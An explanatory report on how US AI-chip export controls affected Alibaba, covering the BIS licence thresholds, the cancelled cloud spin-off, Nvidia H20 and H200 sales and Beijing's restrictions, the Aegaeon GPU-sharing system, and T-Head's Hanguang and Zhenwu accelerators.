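# Alibaba under US chip export controls and its in-house AI chips

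## How the US chip rules work and why Alibaba cancelled its cloud spin-off

Alibaba Group is a Chinese e-commerce company based in Hangzhou. It also runs Alibaba Cloud, the largest cloud computing business in China, which rents servers and software to other firms and trains Qwen, a family of large language models. This work depends on AI accelerators, chips that do neural network arithmetic quickly. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. A company needs accelerators to build a model from data (training) and to run the finished model to answer requests (inference). A cloud provider needs even more, because its customers want to rent them for their own models.

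The United States requires a licence to export the most powerful accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022 and a stricter one on 17 October 2023. A month later, Alibaba cancelled a plan to list its cloud business as a separate company, citing the chip rules. Some analysts immediately doubted this explanation. How well it holds up depends on which chips the 2023 rule restricted that the 2022 rule had not.

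### Which chips need a licence

Under both rules, a seller needs a licence to ship a chip to China if the chip's technical specifications reach the thresholds in entry 3A090 of the US control list. The requirement covers chips made in America. It also covers the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, because a companion provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology.

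Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be 4,800 or more. Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other accelerators, also had to reach a threshold. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives that threshold as 600 gigabytes per second, counted in both directions over all inputs and outputs. Interconnect bandwidth matters because the many accelerators training a large model have to keep passing intermediate results to each other.

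Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processor and the same score, but its links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 needed no licence, and buyers gave up very little computing power by choosing it.

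The 2023 rule closed that route. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency explained that some chips below the 2022 limits offered nearly the same capability for training AI models. It therefore dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test, as the National Law Review noted, and relied on two other measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

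Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the calculation D = A × B + C. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the number on the datasheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. TPP uses the rate for dense matrices, not the faster rate many datasheets also quote for sparse matrices, where the hardware can skip zeros. Die area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means the processor dies of any recent accelerator.

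A data-centre chip falls into the upper tier of the control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. It falls into the lower tier if its TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and its density is from 1.6 up to 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is from 3.2 up to 5.92. Under the 2023 rule, BIS would normally refuse applications to export upper-tier chips to China, a policy known as a presumption of denial. It kept this policy until January 2026, when it moved to case-by-case review for some of these chips, such as Nvidia's H200. For lower-tier chips, the 2023 rule allowed the seller to notify BIS and go ahead if the agency raised no objection within 25 days.

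The density measure stops buyers from replacing one large restricted chip with several small ones. If Nvidia had cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800. But the area would also halve, so the density would stay at about 6.0 and each half would still fall in the upper tier.

Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, took the opposite approach by putting little computing power on a large die. It uses the same die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, but delivers about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, roughly 15 percent of the H100's rate. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rules would have covered a chip with that TPP.

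| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Licence under 2022 test? | Licence under 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The last row also shows a side effect of the redesign. Because the test no longer covered interconnect, Nvidia could give the H20 links more than twice as fast as the A800's, though the H20 had much less computing power.

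### Controls on a country and lists of companies

The licence requirement depends on the chip's destination, not on whether the buyer is on a blacklist, so it applied to Alibaba in 2022 and 2023 although no US list named the company. Under the 2023 rule, a seller also needs a licence to ship a controlled chip to a company outside China if that company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so the requirement also covers shipments to a subsidiary in Singapore or Germany.

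BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. In 2023 it only asked cloud providers for comments on remote access, in which a customer rents time on chips that someone else owns. It did not regulate remote access until its rule of November 2026.

By staying off the lists, a company in Alibaba's position could still buy anything below the thresholds, including the H20 at first, along with ordinary servers, components and software. US suppliers need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist. BIS is likely to refuse the licence, according to Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

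Alibaba Group is not on the Entity List, but one of its subsidiaries is. On 23 November 2026 BIS added Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), which belongs to Alibaba's cloud holding company, along with six firms from the group around Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. According to Liang, corporate records show that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for contractual obligations. The pledge is evidence of a financial link but does not by itself establish that any chips went to China. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues.

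Apex's Entity List status does not extend to its parent, Alibaba Group. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending Entity List limits to firms at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Even in force, the rule would not apply to Alibaba Group because of Apex's listing, since it extends limits from owners to subsidiaries.

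Alibaba itself is on a different list. In June 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "Chinese military company" under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) cites as grounds an indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The notice alleges a direct tie to the People's Liberation Army for some other companies, but not for Alibaba.

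This list governs Pentagon purchasing. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* describes a ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed firms from 30 June 2026, extending to indirect contracts a year later, and no immediate sanctions. Investors reacted calmly to the listing, and Alibaba's New York shares fell 1 percent that day (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba sued over the designation (CBS News, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*), and a judge granted it a reprieve in July (Dent, 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*). In late October a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing a related ban on Pentagon business with any firm that lobbies for Alibaba (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*). The outcome of that case won't affect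 the limits on accelerators, which come from a different department under a different law.

### The plan to separate the cloud business

In late March 2023 Alibaba announced that it would split into six business groups covering domestic e-commerce, international e-commerce, cloud computing, local services such as food delivery, logistics, and media. NDTV reported that each group could seek its own funding through a public listing. In May Alibaba set out a plan to distribute the cloud group's shares to its shareholders and list the group as an independent company within 12 months. At that point Nvidia could still sell the A800 in China without a licence.

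Daniel Zhang was to lead the spin-off, stepping down as Alibaba's chairman and chief executive to run the cloud business full time. On 10 September 2023 he unexpectedly left the cloud job as well. Eddie Wu, the new group chief executive, took it over, and Joseph Tsai became group chairman. Alibaba said at the time that the spin-off would still go ahead, under a management team it had yet to appoint.

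Five weeks later BIS released the new rule. It formally took effect on 17 November, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had made the licence requirement immediate for several of its chips, including the A800.

Alibaba called off the spin-off on 16 November in its *Announcement of the September Quarter 2023 Results* (2023). The announcement warns that the export controls may "materially and adversely affect" the cloud group's ability to offer products and services and to perform under existing contracts, and may limit the company's ability to upgrade its technology. It gives a narrower, financial reason for cancelling the spin-off. The rules had created uncertainty about the cloud group's prospects, so a full spin-off "may not achieve the intended effect of shareholder value enhancement". According to TechNode (2023), Tsai said Alibaba would instead pursue growth from demand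 for AI and continue to operate the cloud business independently.

The shares fell 9.4 percent in New York that day, to $79.11, and were down about 10 percent in Hong Kong the following afternoon, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Sinks After Saying It Won't Fully Spin Off Cloud Business*. The chip rules are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since they had been public for a month, and Fortune (2023) reported the fall in the context of a run of bad news for the company. Filings that same day showed that family trusts of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, intended to sell about $870 million of stock.

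### Were the chip rules the real reason?

The chip rules could plausibly have led Alibaba to cancel the spin-off. In late 2023, the case for buying shares in a cloud company rested largely on AI. A separately listed cloud company that could no longer buy leading accelerators would have had to tell investors in its listing documents that it might be unable to serve its customers. It would also have had to fund any workaround itself, without cash from Alibaba's shopping platforms. The weakness of this explanation is that Alibaba gave no figures to support it. In its release, Alibaba warned of what "may" happen but did not quantify its stock of chips or the contracts at risk.

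Analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, were sceptical. They thought Alibaba would already have allowed for such bans in its plans, and that the change of leadership was a likelier cause. They were partly right, since the plan came seven months after the first US rule and Alibaba knew it was exposed. But the A800 stayed on sale until the second rule, so a board that approved a listing in May 2023 could reasonably have counted on a supply of A800s that was gone by November.

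Weak growth is another possible reason for the cancellation. Cloud revenue rose by only 2 percent year on year, to 27.6 billion yuan ($3.8 billion). Constellation Research's *Alibaba hits brakes on cloud spin off plans* gives the unit's operating profit, before amortisation, as $193 million, about 5 percent of revenue. A business with those results would have been hard to sell to new shareholders at a good price. Alibaba attributed the slow growth to its decision to cut low-margin project contracts, and said that public cloud revenue had increased. The export rule cannot explain the slow growth, because the quarter ended on 30 September, before BIS issued the rule. The cloud business was therefore already a doubtful candidate for a listing. Alibaba had also made the cloud group smaller that quarter by moving DingTalk, its workplace software, out of it.

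The best evidence for a broader change of mind is how Alibaba treated its other businesses. In the November release, it also suspended the listing of Freshippo, a grocery chain unaffected by the chip rules, and blamed market conditions. Its logistics arm, Cainiao, had just applied to list in Hong Kong, but Alibaba withdrew the application in March 2024. Within a year of the six-way split, the new managers had stopped the cloud, Freshippo and Cainiao separations. The November results were also the first under the new leadership, as the South China Morning Post noted in *Alibaba cancels cloud unit spin-off over US AI chip curbs*, and new leaders often use their first results to drop plans they did not make.

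But Alibaba repeated its commitment to the spin-off in September, after Zhang had left and Wu and Tsai had taken over. The October rule was the largest known change between that statement and the cancellation. Most likely, the rule prompted the decision and the managers' wish to keep the cloud business closely tied to Alibaba made it permanent. Uncertainty about chips is a good reason to postpone a listing but a weaker reason to abandon one, and Alibaba only postponed Freshippo's.

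Tencent, Alibaba's main Chinese rival in technology, sounded much less alarmed. On 15 November 2023, the day before Alibaba's announcement, Tencent's president Martin Lau told analysts that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China, enough to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. But he added that the ban would limit Tencent's ability to rent out such chips through its cloud. Alibaba's warning was also about services and contracts for customers. A stockpile large enough to train one company's models can be far too small for a business that rents accelerators to thousands of others, which is the kind of business Alibaba was proposing to list.

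Later statements from Alibaba fit both explanations. In its next results, in February 2024, Alibaba (2024) said its top priority was to revive growth in e-commerce and cloud computing, which it now treated as two core businesses of a single company. That April, Tsai told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that the US restrictions had definitely affected Alibaba's cloud business and its ability to offer high-end computing to customers. Tsai expected that Chinese companies could keep training large models for another year or 18 months with the chips they already had, and thought China would eventually make its own high-end accelerators.

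## Which Nvidia chips Alibaba could buy: US licences and Beijing's pressure

The H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just under the October 2023 limits, went on sale in China in early 2024. For about a year it was the best Nvidia chip for large language models that Alibaba could import without a licence. Washington began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. That summer it agreed to allow sales again, and within weeks Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Much the same happened in 2026 with the H200, a far more powerful chip. Beijing published few of its instructions, so the evidence for most of them comes from news reports citing unnamed people.

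### Why the H20 suited inference better than training

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory and do about two operations with each. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so serving a single user requires only about one operation per byte read. Any modern accelerator can do far more than that, so the speed of its memory determines how fast the answer appears. The H20 has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and is larger and faster than the H100's.

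| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Operations possible per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 37 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 206 |

An H20 takes 16 milliseconds to read a model whose 32 billion weights fill 64 GB, so it can give a single user up to 62 tokens per second. An H100 takes 19 milliseconds and can give up to 52. The H20 also has 32 GB of memory left for the working data of conversations in progress, twice as much as the H100.

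Providers usually serve many users at once, reading the model's weights once for all of them. The H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at around 40 simultaneous users, while the H100 can serve more with little slowdown. The H20 is also slow to process long prompts, because the model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, which takes a lot of computation.

Training is almost entirely arithmetic, with about six operations per weight for every token of training data. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips sustain 40 percent of their peak rate, 10,000 H100s finish in under six days and 10,000 H20s in about 38. Alibaba could train on H20s, but it needed nearly seven to match one H100.

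### What Alibaba bought

Alibaba does not publish how many Nvidia chips it owns, but it has commented on its spending and shortages. In February 2025 it promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That August its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that Alibaba's backup plan for changes in chip supply and policy involved working with several partners. In November 2025 he said that the company could not add servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders, and that even GPUs three to five years old (from about the time of the first US rule or earlier) were running at full capacity.

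Press reports give larger and more specific numbers, but they usually lump several buyers together. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024. In April 2025 The Information reported that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of that year. At the usual press estimate of $12,000 to $15,000 per H20, that would be over a million chips. Nvidia's accounts suggest that far fewer arrived. Nvidia booked $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025 and could not ship another $2.5 billion because of the new licence requirement.

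### The H20: Washington reopens sales and Beijing objects

The US government informed Nvidia of that requirement on 9 April 2025 and said five days later that it would last indefinitely. Commerce published no rule. The public learned of the change from a securities filing, in which Nvidia said the government's reason was the risk that Chinese supercomputers would use the chips. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 test had ignored these features, which made the H20 good at inference. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and commitments it could no longer use, and Alibaba was left with the chips that had already arrived.

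On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume sales and that the government had assured it of licences. BIS began issuing them in August. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, and President Trump confirmed the arrangement on 11 August. Its legality was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of August Nvidia said the government had still not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

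By then the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had publicly summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, but its worry about future chips had some basis, because a bill before the US Congress would have required location checks.

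Chinese officials issued the instructions to buyers privately. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that they had sent companies notices discouraging the use of H20s, especially for government work. The Information reported that China's internet regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others to suspend Nvidia purchases. Alibaba did not confirm this, but Nvidia's results are consistent with it. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July, and its total H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the lack of orders.

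Nvidia had meanwhile prepared a weaker chip that needed no licence, the RTX Pro 6000D, with ordinary graphics memory about a third as fast as the H20's. On 17 September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had ordered Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing it and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards and, according to the newspaper, told their server suppliers to stop work after receiving the order. The regulator published nothing about it. Reuters had reported on 16 September that large buyers were lukewarm about the card, so Alibaba may have given up little. On 15 September, China's market regulator had announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law over an earlier acquisition. This put further pressure on Nvidia but did not restrict its customers.

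In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on more advanced projects. Beijing did not publish this guidance either. The guidance left Alibaba free to use Nvidia chips in data centres it paid for itself. In state-funded data centres, Chinese accelerators, including the Zhenwu series from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, would no longer have to compete with Nvidia's chips.

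### The H200: 75,000 approved, perhaps 10,000 delivered

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025, and in December announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20, and its TPP of about 15,800 is well within the upper tier of the export control.

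In January 2026, BIS put the change into effect with a rule on case-by-case review. Applicants must show that the exports will not reduce the chip production capacity available to US customers, that the buyer has compliance procedures, including customer screening, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026)). The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the government can charge an import tariff instead of a constitutionally doubtful tax on exports.

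US licensing data for December 2025 to May 2026 show that companies asked to ship over 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 150,000 for Tencent and 43,000 for Baidu. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the data on 19 November 2026, as reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The Alibaba figure is the firmest available, but it covers approvals rather than shipments and does not separate Nvidia's chips from AMD's.

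Beijing set its own conditions on these purchases. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let H200s in, and two weeks later that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. By May, according to Reuters, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers. Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). The chips were to be used for training, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. But the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China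 or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 H200s each, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. The House data instead list allowances of 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and these figures deserve more trust because they come from licensing documents.

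By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Two unnamed people gave that figure in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. One person also said several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The report does not name the companies, so Alibaba's share is unconfirmed. If Alibaba was among them, it had received about an eighth of the chips Washington had approved for it by May.

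On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason, and put sales of these chips in China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). If that sum covered the 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had booked most of the stock in another quarter or not at all, or the stockpile estimate was too high.

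A halt makes commercial sense for Nvidia while Beijing is holding up so many chips, but US politics may also have contributed. Members of Congress were attacking the company's China sales, and at a Senate hearing on 3 December some lawmakers accused Jensen Huang, who was chief executive again by then, of lying about them (CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)).

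### A weaker card that both governments allow

While the H200s were on hold, Alibaba turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card with 84 GB of graphics memory that Nvidia unveiled in September 2026. US rules allow its sale to China. ChinaTechNews.com's *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) relays a report by The Information that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had asked companies how many cards they wanted and what they would use them for, and had told some that it intended to approve the purchases. The ministry made no public statement. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had reportedly blocked a similar card.

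Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together ordered more than three million of the cards, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia cannot make nearly enough of them. One source expected buyers to get 5 to 10 percent of their orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies, and another put worldwide production in 2027 at three million at most. Chinese orders alone exceeded six million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* gives an even lower estimate. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need, so the orders probably overstate real demand. Nvidia blamed "outdated" US curbs, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.

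### Why Beijing holds back and the companies keep ordering

Beijing cites security, but its conduct suggests that it is more concerned about dependence on US chips. A backdoor would be as dangerous in a training cluster as anywhere else, yet in 2026 officials were willing to allow H200s for training while wanting Chinese chips used for inference. That division makes sense as industrial policy, because Chinese accelerators are closest to being good enough at inference, and orders from Alibaba and its rivals pay for the next generation. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who think Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up the goal of self-sufficiency. National pride may also have mattered. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders took offence in July 2025 when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers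 "addicted" to American technology.

This policy makes it harder for a company to compete to train the best model, because Chinese chips have yet to match the H200 for training and switching to them means changing software as well. Nvidia's accelerators run programs written for CUDA, the programming platform it introduced in 2006. Engineers have since built CUDA libraries for nearly every step of training, and companies such as Alibaba write their own low-level routines to make a particular chip run faster. To use another maker's accelerator, engineers have to rewrite and retune those routines, then check that long training runs still give sound results. Common frameworks such as PyTorch handle part of this work, and inference is easier to move because it uses fewer kinds of operation. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips,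 failed repeatedly, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while keeping Huawei's for inference.

Prices give some idea of the companies' demand for these chips. In late October 2026, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited in AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile.

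### Aegaeon: serving more models with fewer H20s

Alibaba also tried to get more from the chips it had. At SOSP 2025, a leading conference on computer systems, Xiang and colleagues from Peking University and Alibaba Cloud presented *Aegaeon*, a system for sharing GPUs among many models. Alibaba Cloud's marketplace offers many models, most of which get few requests. GPUs reserved for a single one of these models sit idle between requests. The researchers found that 17.7 percent of the marketplace's GPUs were serving only 1.35 percent of its requests.

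Earlier systems let models share a GPU but usually switched only when a request had finished, which limited them to two or three models per GPU. For example, if each model receives requests at random, one every 30 seconds on average, and takes 15 seconds to answer, the chance that it is busy at any moment is 1 − e^(−15/30), or 39 percent. A hundred such models need about 39 GPUs, or one for every two and a half models.

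Aegaeon can switch models partway through an answer, between tokens. It uses some GPUs to read prompts and others to generate text. On the prompt GPUs, it groups waiting requests for the same model to reduce switching. On the others, each model gets a short turn and produces text faster than the user needs it, so the surplus covers the wait until its next turn. This only works if switching is quick. Aegaeon keeps the serving software running instead of restarting it for each model, manages GPU memory itself, and moves the working data of paused conversations to the server's main memory while other work continues. These measures cut the overhead of switching by 97 percent.

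A GPU could then serve up to seven models. In the researchers' experiments, Aegaeon handled 2 to 2.5 times as many requests per second as earlier systems. Alibaba Cloud also ran it in its marketplace for more than three months, with dozens of models of up to 72 billion parameters. The number of H20s needed to serve them fell by 82 percent, from 1,192 to 213. Average GPU utilisation rose from between 13 and 34 percent to 48 percent.

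The 82 percent saving applies to models whose GPUs had been mostly idle. A popular model that keeps its GPUs busy all day leaves no spare capacity for other models, so Alibaba could not expect nearly as large a saving across its whole cloud. The trial freed 979 chips, which was useful when Alibaba could no longer buy H20s but was little more than 1 percent of the 75,000 chips that Washington later approved.

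Training leaves even less spare chip time to share. A training run keeps thousands of accelerators working on one model continuously for weeks, and its speed depends on how much arithmetic they can do. Pausing the run to let another model use the chips would only delay it. Better software can reduce waste in training too, but only by bringing busy chips closer to their peak speed, and the H20's peak is low.

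## T-Head's AI chips, from Hanguang 800 to Zhenwu

Alibaba began designing its own chips four years before Washington restricted AI accelerators. In April 2018 it announced the purchase of C-Sky Microsystems, a Hangzhou company that designed small processors for embedded devices. The US government had just banned American companies from selling components to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, which showed the danger of relying on foreign chips. That September Alibaba announced a new subsidiary, T-Head, known in Chinese as Pingtouge, a nickname for the honey badger. T-Head combined C-Sky with the chip research unit of DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong*.

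T-Head also designs server processors and storage controllers. Its first AI accelerator, the Hanguang 800 (September 2019), could run trained models but not train them, and it mostly ran image-recognition models. The Zhenwu series, which Alibaba launched in 2026, can both train and run large language models.

### The Hanguang 800, an inference chip for images

Development of the Hanguang 800 started in early 2018, before T-Head existed, according to *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (Cutress, 2020). Much of Alibaba's AI work then consisted of convolution, in which a program slides a small grid of weights across an image and reuses the same weights at every position. A convolutional network therefore does a lot of arithmetic with few weights.

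*Hanguang 800 NPU* (Jiao, Han and Long, 2020) describes T-Head's chip as having four cores, each with 48 MB of SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor, and no external memory. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, has about 26 million weights, which take up 26 MB as 8-bit integers, so each core can hold a complete copy. The server loads the weights once and then sends in images, and the chip works on one image while the next is arriving. Converting ResNet-50 from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers slightly reduced the share of images it labelled correctly, from 75.18 to 74.93 percent.

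The Hanguang 800 processed 78,563 images per second on ResNet-50, against 5,402 for Nvidia's T4 inference card. Each image needs about 7.6 billion operations, so the chip sustained 72 percent of its peak of 825 trillion operations per second. It reached full speed with one image at a time, returning each result in 0.11 milliseconds, while a GPU needs large batches of images to reach full speed.

In *Alibaba's Hanguang 800*, Peddie puts the chip's efficiency at about 500 images per second per watt, but the chip did not achieve that at full speed. On a slightly heavier version of ResNet-50, Jiao and colleagues reported 69,307 images per second, with an efficiency of 248 images per second per watt. For Nvidia's A100, which unlike the Hanguang 800 can also train models, they reported 23,973 images per second and 74 per watt.

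Merchants were uploading about a billion product images a day to Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba Cloud said the Hanguang 800 cut the time to categorise them for search and recommendations from an hour to five minutes, though it did not say how many chips it was comparing. By 2020 about 62 percent of the chips in use handled images and video, and nearly all the rest handled recommendations. T-Head estimated that the chips halved the total cost of this work compared with servers using Nvidia's T4. Alibaba never sold the chip, but its cloud customers could rent servers containing it.

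A large language model is far too big for this design. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 32 GB even at 8 bits per weight, which would fill the memory of 167 Hanguang 800s before they stored any of a user's conversation. The server could instead keep the weights in its main memory and send them to the chip for every token, but the connection between them carries about 32 GB per second, so each token would take about a second. An H20 takes 16 milliseconds per token, even with 16-bit weights. The chip also can't train such a model, because training changes weights by amounts too small for 8-bit integers and requires storing the intermediate results of every layer.

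### The three Zhenwu chips

T-Head's next accelerators used the same layout as Nvidia's, with high-bandwidth memory beside a programmable processor. The public first saw one in September 2025, when China Central Television showed an Alibaba chip called the PPU in a report on a China Unicom data centre. T-Head officially launched the chip as the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026, and Caixin Global (2026) confirmed that it was the PPU. A T-Head roadmap in Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024, soon after the H20 went on sale.

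The M890 followed in May 2026 and the V900 in September. T-Head had planned the V900 for the third quarter of 2027 but now expects to start mass production in the first quarter of that year. Alibaba Cloud repeated that date on 19 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *阿里云真武V900芯片明年一季度量产，AI超节点集群可扩至50万卡* (2026).

| Chip | Public debut | Memory | Interconnect bandwidth (GB per second) | Number formats | Chips in one supernode | Status in December 2026 |
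|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | September 2025 as the PPU; launched January 2026 | 96 GB HBM2e | 700 | 16-bit floating point and 8-bit integer, among others | 16 | In use |
| Zhenwu M890 | May 2026 | 144 GB HBM3 | 800 | 32-bit to 4-bit floating point | 64 or 128 | In use |
| Zhenwu V900 | September 2026 | 216 GB, type not published | 1,200 | 32-bit to 4-bit floating point | More than 1,000 | Production due in early 2027 |

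Memory capacity determines how large a model a group of chips can hold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, takes up 1,342 GB at 16 bits per weight. A server with sixteen 810Es has 1,536 GB, which leaves 194 GB for the working data of users' conversations. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* warned that this set-up could run short of memory and serve fewer users at once, and recommended an 8-bit version.

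A model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up a quarter of the memory it needs at 16 bits, and the chip can read it four times as fast. But a 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values, so rounding errors are large. The V900 supports more versions of the formats MXFP8 and MXFP4, in which a small block of numbers shares a scaling factor. The shared factor lets MXFP4's 16 values cover a narrow range in one block and a wide range in the next. Low precision is most useful for inference. Developers train mainly in 16-bit and, increasingly, 8-bit formats.

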